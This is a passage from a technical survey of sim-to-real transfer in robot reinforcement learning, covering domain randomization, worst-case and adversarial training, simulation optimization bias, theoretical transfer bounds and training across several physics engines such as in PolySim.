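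Selective exploitation is harder to prevent. The tail and worst-case objectives give it the same score as the ordinary gait, and the average gives it the highest score. The first two would penalize it only if recognizing the faulty simulator lowered its score in the others, for example because it spent a moment testing the floor. On a real robot, a selective policy would walk normally unless its first readings happened to resemble those of the faulty simulator, in which case it would try the exploit and fall.

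Averaging across simulators can also select an unsafe policy without an exploit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example with a limit on expected damage. No matter how engineers weight the simulators, training selects an action that breaks the limit in the real environment, even if every simulator is arbitrarily close to that environment. According to *SPiDR*, averaging is only part of the cause, because any small mismatch can push a policy over a hard limit.

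### Training on the worst episodes

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) turned the tail objective into a practical algorithm. Each iteration draws 240 simulators and runs one episode in each. The algorithm ranks the episodes by return and updates the policy on only the worst fraction $\epsilon$, which is 24 episodes when $\epsilon = 0.1$. Because each simulator contributes only one episode, some of the selected episodes may have gone badly by chance rather than because the simulator was difficult.

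Starting with a small $\epsilon$ made learning unstable, because the selection removes the good episodes an untrained policy needs to learn what works. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the episodes for 100 iterations, then switched to the chosen $\epsilon$ for another 100.

In their main test, Rajeswaran and colleagues used a one-legged robot, simulated in MuJoCo, that earned reward for hopping forward and staying upright. The simulators varied the robot's torso mass by up to 50% in either direction, ground friction by 25%, foot joint damping by 60%, and joint inertia by 50%. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy on a single simulator with every parameter at its mean, then tested all the policies across a grid of parameter values.

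| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All episodes ($\epsilon = 1$) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

A return above about 2,500 means that the robot hopped for the whole episode without falling. The policy trained on one simulator scored below that in more than half of the tests, the policy trained on the average in more than a quarter, and the policy trained on the worst 10% in fewer than one in ten. Varying the simulators nearly doubled the mean return. Focusing on the worst 10% then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. Focusing on the worst 5% lowered the mean again without raising the 10th percentile.

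Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested robustness to what they called unmodeled effects. They kept torso mass fixed in training while varying the other parameters, then changed the mass in the test. The policy tolerated a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had varied mass too. The experiment shows that robustness to some parametric errors can extend to others. But MuJoCo represents mass correctly, so the experiment doesn't test a structural error such as a faulty contact rule.

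### Training against an adversary

Another approach replaces the random draw with an opponent. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to push the simulated robot at chosen points, such as its feet, in whatever way most reduced its return. If $\phi$ stands for the weights of this adversary and $R(\theta,\phi)$ for the robot's return, training aims at

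$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\phi}\, R(\theta,\phi)$$

The algorithm alternates between training the policy against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed policy. A permanently fixed adversary would be less useful because the policy might learn to counter only that adversary's behavior.

The adversary's pushes can imitate simulator errors that no parameter covers. With the one-legged hopper, the adversary learned to counteract gravity and reduce friction while the foot was on the ground, and to push sideways while the robot was in the air. But it can only apply forces at the chosen points and up to a set strength, so an exploit survives if it adds more reward than those forces can remove.

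Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an adversary and 50 without one on each of five simulated tasks. In the undisturbed simulator, the best policies trained with an adversary scored 7% higher at running with two legs (5,444 against 5,093) and 8% higher at walking (5,854 against 5,418). On the other three tasks, the scores were equal or within about 1%. Policies trained with an adversary also performed better when the mass or friction changed. The policies without an adversary had trained in a single simulator, so the experiment doesn't show that an adversary works better than randomization.

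The adversary's strength plays the same role as $\epsilon$ in EPOpt, since a stronger adversary drives training toward worse outcomes. If the adversary is too strong, the robot can never succeed and learns nothing. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the policy, which makes its pushes too aggressive and destabilizes training.

### Why most training keeps the average

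Despite these alternatives, the average remains the standard objective. Muratore and colleagues use it to define domain randomization. More recently, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026), for example, still trains on episodes with randomly drawn parameters. One likely reason is convenience. The average works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, has no $\epsilon$ or adversary strength to tune, and uses every episode for training, while EPOpt at $\epsilon = 0.1$ discards nine in ten.

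Training for the worst case can make a policy too cautious, because the hardest simulators in a hand-chosen family may be the least realistic. Suppose that one of ten simulators has a nearly frictionless floor. A good gait scores 10 in the other nine and 0 in that one, while a slow shuffle scores 1 in all ten. Worst-case training selects the shuffle, even though the good gait averages 9 and the shuffle only 1. If no real floor is that slippery, the robot is slower for no benefit. He and Xu conclude that this caution helps when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance needlessly.

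The average has the opposite weakness, because it depends on how likely each simulator is. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that the chance of drawing a simulator close to the real world shrinks exponentially as the number of parameters grows, whereas worst-case training doesn't depend on those probabilities. If the range of each of the pushing task's 95 parameters is split at its median, a random draw puts every value in the same half as the real robot's only about once in $4\times10^{28}$ tries. Training with so many parameters therefore relies on the policy to generalize from simulators that are all wrong in some respect.

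### What over-wide ranges cost

Even under the average objective, widening the ranges makes training harder and policies more cautious. These effects can be small when the ranges are modest. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance a pendulum while varying the quadrotor's mass, inertia and motor response by 10% in either direction. The randomized policy earned slightly less reward than an ordinary one during training (398 against 428), but more in 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters (643 against 440).

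Widening the ranges doesn't steadily increase the benefit. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained policies on 18 simulated tasks with three learning algorithms and five levels of randomization, including none. The narrowest nonzero level varied body mass by up to 15% in either direction, and the widest varied it from half to 1.8 times the standard value. They tested the policies in simulators with parameters farther from standard than the narrowest level allowed. The two widest levels covered every test condition but didn't consistently beat the narrower ones. On a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, narrow randomization did well even though every test lay outside its range.

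Hamed and colleagues explain that wide ranges make the learning problem harder and give the policy less experience in any one region of the range. No algorithm handled this consistently better than the others. All the tests ran in versions of the same engine, and the transfer results came from the best of several training runs, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a single run would perform.

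*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) found that a humanoid robot followed commanded forward speeds most accurately after training with intermediate randomization ranges. Its typical error was 0.20 meters per second, compared with 0.35 after training with narrow ranges and 0.27 with wide ones. The ranges made little difference to sideways movement and turning.

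A policy trained across widely different physics may behave conservatively even on a robot that matches the standard settings, which is a particular problem for fast and precise tasks (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). *Physical AI* (2026) adds that randomizing over very broad ranges can make a policy cautious without fixing the failures that occur in deployment.

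Engineers can limit these drawbacks by starting with narrow ranges and widening them automatically as the policy improves, or by using measurements of the real robot to choose the ranges. Yonezawa and colleagues instead use a conventional controller, designed for the standard parameter values, and train a policy only to correct its output. The conventional controller already performs reasonably in the first episode, so the policy has less to learn as the ranges widen. They used this method to damp vibrations in a vehicle powertrain, and the policy ran on a physical test bench without further tuning.

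## How much protection does a set of simulators give in theory?

In theory, training on more simulators reduces the benefit of exploiting any one of them if their errors differ, but it does not reduce an error that they all share. Proofs that a policy trained with domain randomization will also do well on the real robot require a stronger assumption, realizability, which means that one of the simulators matches the real world exactly.

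### Why the best score in simulation is too high

Training uses a sample of simulators, not the whole family. Suppose the program draws $n$ simulators with settings $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ and scores a policy by its average return on them:

$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

For a policy chosen before the draw, this score is correct on average, because favorable and unfavorable samples balance out. For the policy that training selects, the score is usually too high. Training looks for the highest score, and a policy can reach it either by being good or by happening to suit the sample. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the expected excess the simulation optimization bias:

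$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average return over the whole family. The bias can't be negative. Let $\theta^{*}$ be the best policy for the whole family. In any sample, the highest score is at least the score of $\theta^{*}$. Averaged over all possible samples, the score of $\theta^{*}$ equals $J(\theta^{*})$, so the average highest score is at least $J(\theta^{*})$. The two are equal only if $\theta^{*}$ has the highest score with probability 1.

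Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person sitting in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, who wants to set the spring so that the flight is as low as possible on average. A sample of 30 planets rarely contains Mars and Venus in exactly their true proportions, so the best setting for the sample is slightly wrong for the family. The best result on 30 samples looked about 0.9 meters better than any setting can achieve on average.

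The bias never grows as the sample gets larger. A policy's average score over $n+1$ simulators equals the mean of its average scores over the $n+1$ subsets that each leave out one simulator. Fitting a separate policy to each subset gives a mean score at least as high as fitting one policy to all of them. The expected best score therefore falls or stays the same with each added simulator, while the true optimum does not change.

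Many current training programs draw new simulators for every episode and run very many episodes, so this bias is probably small for them. But $b_n$ only compares a sample of simulators with the family it came from, so it leaves out any difference between the whole family and the real robot.

### Using fresh simulators to decide when to stop

Engineers can't compute the bias directly, because they would need the best policy for the whole family. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much a trained policy loses compared with that unknown best policy. This loss, $G(\theta) = J(\theta^{*}) - J(\theta)$, is the optimality gap. Their algorithm, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), works as follows:

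1. The program draws a set of simulators and trains a candidate policy on them.
2. It draws a fresh set and trains a copy of the candidate further on that set, which gives a reference policy. It repeats this with several fresh sets.
3. It runs the candidate and the reference in each fresh simulator, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and records how much more the reference earns.
4. It averages these differences and computes an upper confidence limit for the average.
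5. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, training ends. Otherwise the program starts again with more simulators.

The reference policies have an advantage because they were trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If each is the best possible policy for its set, its expected lead over the candidate is $G(\theta) + b_n$. Neither term can be negative, so a small expected lead means both are small. In practice, reinforcement learning may find a poor reference, which makes the candidate look better than it is. When a reference earns less reward than the candidate, SPOTA tries the other references and counts the difference as zero if none of them beats the candidate. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every round trains one candidate and several references.

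Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two laboratory devices without further training. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to its center, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole. Policies trained on one simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the devices they succeeded in only 2 trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained with randomization transferred in most cases. These included policies trained with EPOpt, which lacks SPOTA's stopping rule, so the experiment is better evidence for randomization than for that rule.

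All the policies had a larger reality gap on the cart. The researchers blame effects that their simulator left out, such as wear on the plastic gear that drives the cart. SPOTA's confidence limit doesn't cover such effects, because it applies only to simulators drawn from the training family.

### Why shared errors limit the benefit of averaging

A simple model shows how much a shared error matters. Suppose 1,000 policies would all earn the same return on the real robot, and a simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the simulator will overestimate the return of the best-scoring policy by about 3.24, the expected maximum of 1,000 such errors.

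Averaging each policy's score over four simulators with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error, so the best policy looks only 1.62 too good. If a quarter of the error variance is shared, part of each policy's error is the same in all four simulators. Averaging leaves that part unchanged, and the best policy looks 2.14 too good. With this much shared error, the figure never falls below 1.62, even with unlimited simulators.

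With $k$ simulators and a fraction $\rho$ of the error variance shared, the best of $m$ policies looks too good by

$$e_m\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors in one simulator and $e_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent standard normal values. The table gives the result for $\sigma = 1$.

| Policies compared | One simulator | Four, independent errors | Four, a quarter of variance shared | Unlimited, a quarter shared |
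|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 3.22 | 2.43 |

If simulators share a fraction $\rho$ of their error variance, a set of any size gives no more protection than $1/\rho$ independent simulators. The limit is four when they share a quarter of the variance. When they share half, a thousand simulators do no better than two independent ones. Once a set is large, reducing the shared error therefore helps more than adding simulators of the same kind.

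SPOTA can't detect an error that every simulator in the family shares. If the same twitch produces free energy in all of them, the candidate and reference policies will all use it, and the references won't outperform the candidate.

The model leaves out two features of real training. First, all policies in the model are equally good, whereas a real search also finds some that are truly better, which makes the winner's score less misleading. Second, errors in the model are normally distributed, so very large ones are extremely rare. In real training, an exploit can score so high in one simulator that it wins on the average even though it works in no other.

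### Does harder optimization make the gap wider?

In every column of the table, the overestimate of the winning policy's performance grows from top to bottom. Comparing a million policies instead of a thousand increases it by half, whether the errors are independent or partly shared. A set of simulators reduces the overestimate at each level of search, but more searching still increases it. Reinforcement learning doesn't choose from a fixed list, so nobody can say how many policies a training run effectively compares, but longer runs should correspond to rows further down the table.

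The gap between simulated and real return can widen without the robot getting worse. In the model, the winner's real return stays the same while its simulated return rises. If the policies differed in true quality, the winner's real return would also rise, but more slowly. More training makes the real robot worse only if the optimizer finds policies that sacrifice real performance for simulated reward.

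In 2016, Mauro Birattari's group, which optimizes controllers for swarms of small robots, reported that beyond a certain point, further optimization kept improving the swarms in simulation but made them worse in reality. The group compared this to overfitting in machine learning and suggested stopping the optimization early. Early stopping works even against errors that all the simulators share, because it limits the search, but it gives up any real improvement that more training would have brought. Engineers also need tests outside the training simulators to know when to stop.

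### A guarantee for the real robot

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much a randomized policy loses in the real world. They measure its loss as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$ is the policy's expected return in the real world and $V^{*}_{\text{real}}$ is the highest return any policy could earn there. An episode has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so the loss can never exceed $H$. The proof relies on four assumptions:

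- The set contains $M$ simulators, and one of them matches the real world exactly. Nobody needs to know which one.
- In every simulator, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average.
- The policy has memory, so it can use everything it has observed since the start of the episode.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average return over the $M$ simulators.

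Under these assumptions, the loss is at most of the order

$$D\sqrt{M^{3}\,H\,\log(MH)}$$

The bound grows roughly with the square root of the episode's length, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also show that no policy can guarantee much slower growth, because for some sets of simulators every policy loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ in one of them.

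The proof compares the randomized policy with a simpler one that explores to identify which simulator it is in, then acts accordingly. Suppose the simpler policy loses at most $C$ in every simulator, relative to the best possible policy for that simulator. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its losses over all $M$ simulators add up to at most $MC$. No loss can be negative, so the loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches the real world, is at most $MC$.

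This argument covers the real world only if the real world is in the set, which is the realizability assumption. The average limits the loss in each member of the set but gives no limit for a world outside it.

A policy without memory can't identify which simulator it is in, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to $H$. The theorem holds even for a policy that uses an exploit only in the faulty simulator, because the policy will identify the real world as a different member of the set and act accordingly. If the real world is missing from the set, the policy may misidentify it as the faulty simulator.

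The assumption that the system can get from any state to any other excludes permanent damage. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, a randomized policy can lose an amount proportional to $H$, the worst possible rate. Real hardware does break, as an experiment in Xu and Tran's *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) shows. They trained a controller in a single simulator to swing a pole upright on a cart. On the real device, it switched the motor between full power in one direction and full power in the other within 0.05 seconds. The cart's plastic wheel slipped and broke, ending the experiment after about two seconds, and no later action could have returned the system to its earlier state.

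The bound is also very loose. For example, suppose there are $M = 10$ simulators, $D = 10$ steps, and the constant the formula leaves out is 1. The bound then exceeds $H$, and so is uninformative, for episodes shorter than about 1.7 million steps, which is more than nine hours at 50 actions a second. The theorem is more useful for showing how the loss grows than for predicting how much a particular robot will lose.

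If every two simulators behave clearly differently in at least one situation, the policy can tell them apart quickly, and Chen and colleagues' bound grows with $H$ only as a power of $\log H$. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens this bound from about $M^3\log^3(MH)$ to $M^3\log(MH)$, which still grows with the cube of the number of simulators, $M$.

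For an infinite family, such as one in which friction can take any value in a range, Chen and colleagues still assume that the real world is a member. But the chance of drawing that exact member is zero, so they also require the policy to earn similar returns in all simulators close to the real world. Their bound then divides by the probability of drawing one of these simulators. With dozens of randomized parameters, that probability can be so small that the bound is useless.

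### Newer results for linear control

As far as Xu and Tran know, all bounds for domain randomization require a finite number of possible actions, but motors take continuous commands. Work on linear systems is an exception. It also addresses where the set of simulators comes from and whether training finds the best policy for it, both of which Chen and colleagues take for granted.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study systems of the form

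$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the command and $w_t$ random noise. The controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u_t = Kx_t$, and pays a cost for large states and large commands. The engineer doesn't know $A$ and $B$ and estimates them from $N$ experiments on the real system.

In one of their examples, a small estimation error ruins a controller. Without control, the state grows by 5% per step, but the engineer estimates 1%. The cost function penalizes commands heavily, so the best controller for the estimated system is gentle, $u_t = -0.0424\,x_t$. It shrinks the state by about 3% per step in the estimated system, but in the real system the state still grows by about 0.8% per step, and the cost grows without limit.

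Averaging over a range of systems that includes the real one prevents this. A controller that fails to stabilize even a small part of the range has an infinite average cost, so minimizing the average rules it out. The average therefore gives much the same protection as a worst-case objective. In the earlier example, an exploit that earned 200 in one simulator outweighed nine failures. That can't happen in linear control, where costs can be infinite but never negative, so success in one system can't make up for instability in another.

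Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to design the controller: trust the estimate, minimize the worst case over all systems consistent with the data, or minimize the average over those systems. They prove that with averaging, the excess cost falls in proportion to $1/N$, so doubling the number of experiments halves it. Apart from a constant factor, this is the best any method can achieve with a large amount of data, and trusting the estimate does equally well. Their bound for the worst-case method also falls as $1/N$, but it can be larger by a factor that depends on the system.

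Randomization should help most when data are scarce, but the proof doesn't show this, because it requires more experiments for averaging than for trusting the estimate. In 500 simulated runs on a system with three state variables, however, both averaging and the worst-case method stabilized the system with fewer experiments than trusting the estimate did. Averaging then improved faster than the worst-case method as data accumulated.

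Other papers study whether training can find the controller with the lowest average cost. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient descent finds it for a finite sample of linear systems, provided the systems are similar enough. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) gives a different algorithm, which lowers the average cost with each update and limits the update's size so that the controller still stabilizes every sampled system. This algorithm needs a starting controller that already stabilizes all the samples, and no such controller exists for some pairs of systems, such as the cart with reversed wires. Both results concern only the sampled systems, so neither limits the simulation optimization bias.

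### Fitting the set to recorded data

An engineer with recordings of the real robot can use them to choose the distribution of simulators. Fickinger and colleagues analyze one such method, which fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters by choosing the mean and spread that make the recorded movements most probable. The method then trains a policy on simulators drawn from that distribution.

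Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the average of the fitted distribution converges to the real robot's parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. The proof again assumes realizability, and also that the recordings contain enough information to determine the parameters. If a robot never slides during the recordings, for example, many friction coefficients will explain the data equally well. In such cases, they show that the fitted distribution approaches the set of distributions that can't be distinguished using the data, and it may settle on a wrong one.

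With unlimited data, this method involves no randomization and becomes system identification. Fujinami and colleagues also narrow their range of systems as data come in. In both theories, randomization makes up for a shortage of measurements, and an engineer with enough measurements could train on one correct simulator. Neither theory gives a reason to keep randomizing against a structural error, which fitting cannot remove.

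### When the real world is outside the set

Every physics engine simplifies contact, so no simulator used in training matches the world exactly. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that the family of training simulators covers a real device. Fujinami and colleagues consider robustness to models of the wrong form a key reason for the success of domain randomization in robotics, but they leave the theory of that robustness to future work.

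Fickinger and colleagues do give a bound for this case. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the fitted model and the real world assign to any outcome of the next step. A policy's loss in the real world is then at most its loss in the fitted model plus

$$4H^2\Delta$$

The penalty grows with the square of the episode's length because an early error changes every later state. The loss in a 1,000-step episode can't exceed 1,000, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below 1 in 4,000. Physics engines rarely get $\Delta$ close to that low. If a noise-free simulator misplaces a footstep by a tenth of a millimeter, the predicted and real outcomes don't overlap and $\Delta$ equals 1, its maximum, even though the robot may walk just as well.

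Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, use a similar measure of error to prove that if a simulator's predictions are off by up to $\epsilon$, directly transferring its best policy can't efficiently bring the real loss much below the order of $\epsilon$. The theorem covers a single simulator. The researchers expect domain randomization to fail as well when no parameter setting matches the real system, but they don't prove this. In six trials of pushing a puck with a real robot arm, ordinary transfer never succeeded. Their own method succeeded in all six, but it used the simulator only to learn how to explore and then trained on data from the real arm.

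Randomization has worked better in practice than these results might suggest. For example, Peng and colleagues' policy handled a packet of chips under the puck, which no training simulator had contained. Realizability is enough to prove a guarantee, but a policy can transfer without it. Theory provides no way to tell in advance which errors outside the set are harmless.

### What a held-out test proves

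Engineers can also test a finished policy on simulators it was not trained on. If the policy fails in a fraction $p$ of all simulators in a family, the probability that it passes all $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 draws, this probability is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. If the policy passes all 300, engineers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws.

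This result needs no assumptions about the policy or the physics, but it holds only for the distribution that produced the draws. In Habitat, testing in 300 new buildings would not have revealed that policies relied on sliding along walls, because sliding was on in all of them. A low failure rate over the family also guarantees nothing about one robot, which corresponds to a single setting. For example, a policy that fails only on the slipperiest 1% of floors will fail every time if the robot works on such a floor.

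The draws must also be new. If engineers test many policies and keep one that passes, they bring back the selection effect that makes training scores too high. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 draws, so about five of every 100 such policies will pass. Engineers therefore need to test the policy they keep again, on simulators that weren't used to choose it.

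Testing on a simulator with a different physics engine can reveal errors that new draws from the training family would miss. But the 1% figure doesn't apply to such tests, because a handful of engines is not a random sample from a population that includes the real world. Trials on the real robot come from the right distribution if they cover the conditions in which it will operate. By the same formula, a typical experiment of 28 real trials without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 10%.

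## Is it better to train on several physics engines than to vary one?

Training on several physics engines can prevent exploits that work under every parameter setting of one engine, provided the engines don't all share the underlying error. Most experiments so far favor using several engines, but few compared them with a single engine whose parameters were also randomized, so it is still unclear how much extra engines add to ordinary domain randomization.

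### What stays fixed when only the parameters vary

Varying friction or mass leaves an engine's contact rule unchanged. *Contact Models in Robotics* sorts the common contact rules by which of three physical laws they satisfy. Under Signorini's law, bodies can't pass through each other, and they push on each other only while they touch. Coulomb's law limits friction to the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. Under the principle of maximum dissipation, friction removes as much energy as possible, so it acts directly against the sliding.

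| Contact rule | Signorini | Coulomb | Maximum dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | yes | no | no |
| Cone complementarity | no | yes | yes |
| RaiSim's own rule | yes | yes | no |
| Nonlinear complementarity | yes | yes | yes |

The nonlinear rule keeps all three laws but is the hardest to solve, so most engines simplify at least one of them. The linear rule, for example, simplifies Coulomb's law by replacing a circle with a polygon. The circle represents the friction limit on a real floor, which is usually the same in every direction. If the polygon is a square drawn around the circle, a foot that pushes toward a corner gets up to 41% more grip than one that pushes toward a side. Doubling the friction coefficient doubles the grip in both directions, so the ratio stays the same. A policy that braces its feet diagonally would therefore get extra grip in every simulator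 of the family, however widely engineers vary friction.

Engines also differ in how they solve their equations. Bullet approaches a solution through repeated corrections, while MuJoCo uses a smooth formulation that softens contact, according to *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026). The solver can matter even when two engines use the same equations. This is because the equations sometimes have several solutions and the solver selects one, as Beker, Geist and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026). For example, a rigid four-legged table can divide its weight among its legs in many ways. Time integrators and motor models vary between engines too.

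No physics engine is best at everything, which is a reason to train on several even though using one would be simpler. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) fitted the parameters of several engines to real measurements and found that different engines still did better on different tasks.

### A walking robot and an underwater vehicle

*Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (Boeing and Bräunl, 2012) proposed evolving a controller on several simulators at once and then running it directly on the robot. Boeing's doctoral thesis, *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (2009), describes the method and experiments in detail. The method was partly a response to the kind of exploit that Cheney's soft robots used. Evolved walking gaits often drive the feet into the ground so that the engine pushes the robot forward. Engines correct this penetration in different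 ways, so Boeing reasoned that one gait was unlikely to benefit from it in all of them.

The test robot, Andy2, was 35 centimeters tall and had two legs with five motors each. A genetic algorithm evolved 100 gaits at a time over 500 generations and scored them on distance, speed and posture. In the multi-engine runs, it tested each gait in four engines and added up the scores. Scores ran higher in some engines than in others, so the algorithm first rescaled each engine's scores by their average and spread in the previous generation. A gait whose run ended early in any engine scored zero overall, a rule that resembles a worst-case objective.

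Boeing then ran sixteen evolved gaits on the real robot, eight from single engines and eight from multi-engine runs. One of the single-engine gaits walked, another sometimes managed half a step, and the other six failed. All eight multi-engine gaits walked, six of them about as well as a gait designed by hand. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Simulating with five engines took about four and a half times as long as with one.

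The experiment didn't include gaits evolved in one engine with randomized parameters, so it doesn't show whether using several engines works better than varying one. It does show that training on varied physics beats training on one fixed simulator, as Peng and colleagues later found with varied parameters.

Boeing's other experiment shows how much the choice of engines matters. The Mako, an underwater vehicle 1.34 meters long, had to stay one meter from the wall of a swimming pool. Boeing evolved three controllers, each under a single fluid model. Two of the models, in different engines, applied drag and lift directly to the hull, and the third simulated the water as moving particles. None of these controllers followed the real wall. A controller evolved under both types of model kept a steady distance in five trials, apart from some faulty sonar readings in one of them.

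Boeing also found that controllers could do well in several engines with the same type of fluid model and still fail in the pool. The number of engines is therefore a poor measure of how much protection they give.

### PolySim

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. It trains one policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid in up to three simulators at once: IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. Earlier tools such as HumanoidVerse let engineers switch between simulators but didn't train one policy on all of them at once.

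Each simulator in PolySim runs as a separate program, because different simulators often need incompatible versions of the same software. Another program holds and updates the policy, and a translation layer connects it to the simulators. At the start, this layer converts one description of the robot, the friction, the motor gains and the time step into each simulator's own settings. During training, it converts units and puts sensor readings in a common order, so the policy receives the same kind of input from every simulator. Each update uses experience from all the simulators, so the speed depends almost entirely on the slowest one. One round of training takes 5.0 seconds with three simulators, 4.7 with Genesis alone and 2.1 with IsaacGym alone.

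The policies learned to imitate 14 human motions of varying difficulty from ASAP, an earlier humanoid project. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body ever exceeded half a meter. Lei and colleagues held MuJoCo out of training and did not randomize parameters in this comparison. The table gives the fraction of successful attempts.

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
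|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0.043 | 0.721 | 0.121 |
| IsaacGym | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.500 |
| IsaacSim | 0.143 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| All three | 0.929 | 1.000 | 0.564 |

The abstract of *PolySim* highlights a gain of 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo from training on three simulators rather than on IsaacSim alone, the weakest of the three. The gain over IsaacGym alone, the strongest, is 6.4 points, or about one more motion out of 14. Lei and colleagues report no spread across training runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance. Training on IsaacSim and Genesis together did slightly worse in MuJoCo than training on Genesis alone. Most of the three-simulator result probably comes from including IsaacGym.

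Training on two simulators had a clearer advantage in two other tests on unseen simulators. In IsaacGym, the policy trained on IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded in 40.0% of attempts, compared with 14.3% for the better of the policies trained on only one of them. In IsaacSim, a policy trained on IsaacGym and Genesis succeeded in 82.9% of attempts, compared with 72.1% for the better single-simulator policy.

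Training on several simulators can also be worthwhile even if it only matches training on the best one, because the engineer doesn't have to guess which one is best. Before the test, nobody knew that training in IsaacGym would transfer best to MuJoCo. An engineer who chose one of the three simulators at random would have averaged a success rate of 0.22.

### Training in sequence, randomized parameters and the real robot

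Lei and colleagues also tested a simpler procedure, in which a policy trains in one simulator and then continues in the next. On five motions, this raised success over single-simulator training by 3.5% in IsaacSim and 4.9% in Genesis when those simulators were unseen, and lowered it in IsaacGym and MuJoCo. Adding a third simulator to the sequence reduced success in simulators the policy had already trained in, by 10.7% in IsaacGym. Lei and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Training in sequence is also a poor defense against exploits, because the last stage optimizes the policy's score in a single simulator.

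The most direct comparison with domain randomization covers only one motion, "Kobe". Policies trained in IsaacGym or IsaacSim with randomized parameters succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, while the policy trained in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis always succeeded. But training in IsaacGym and IsaacSim together also gave only 10%. The improvement therefore depended on adding Genesis, which had made little difference when Lei and colleagues added it to IsaacSim in the test with 14 motions. One motion is too little evidence to rank the two methods.

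Policies trained with several simulators and randomized parameters performed their motions on the real G1 without further training. Lei and colleagues didn't run a single-simulator policy on the robot for comparison. Many policies trained in one randomized simulator also transfer to real humanoids, so these successes don't show that the extra simulators helped.

### Different engines or different settings?

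IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use PhysX to compute motion and contact, but policies trained in IsaacGym succeeded in only 32% of attempts in IsaacSim, and those trained in IsaacSim succeeded in only 14% in IsaacGym. Differences outside the engine's basic rules, such as default settings or small differences between the two robot models, probably cause much of this gap. PolySim's translation layer aligns the settings where possible, but some mismatches remain.

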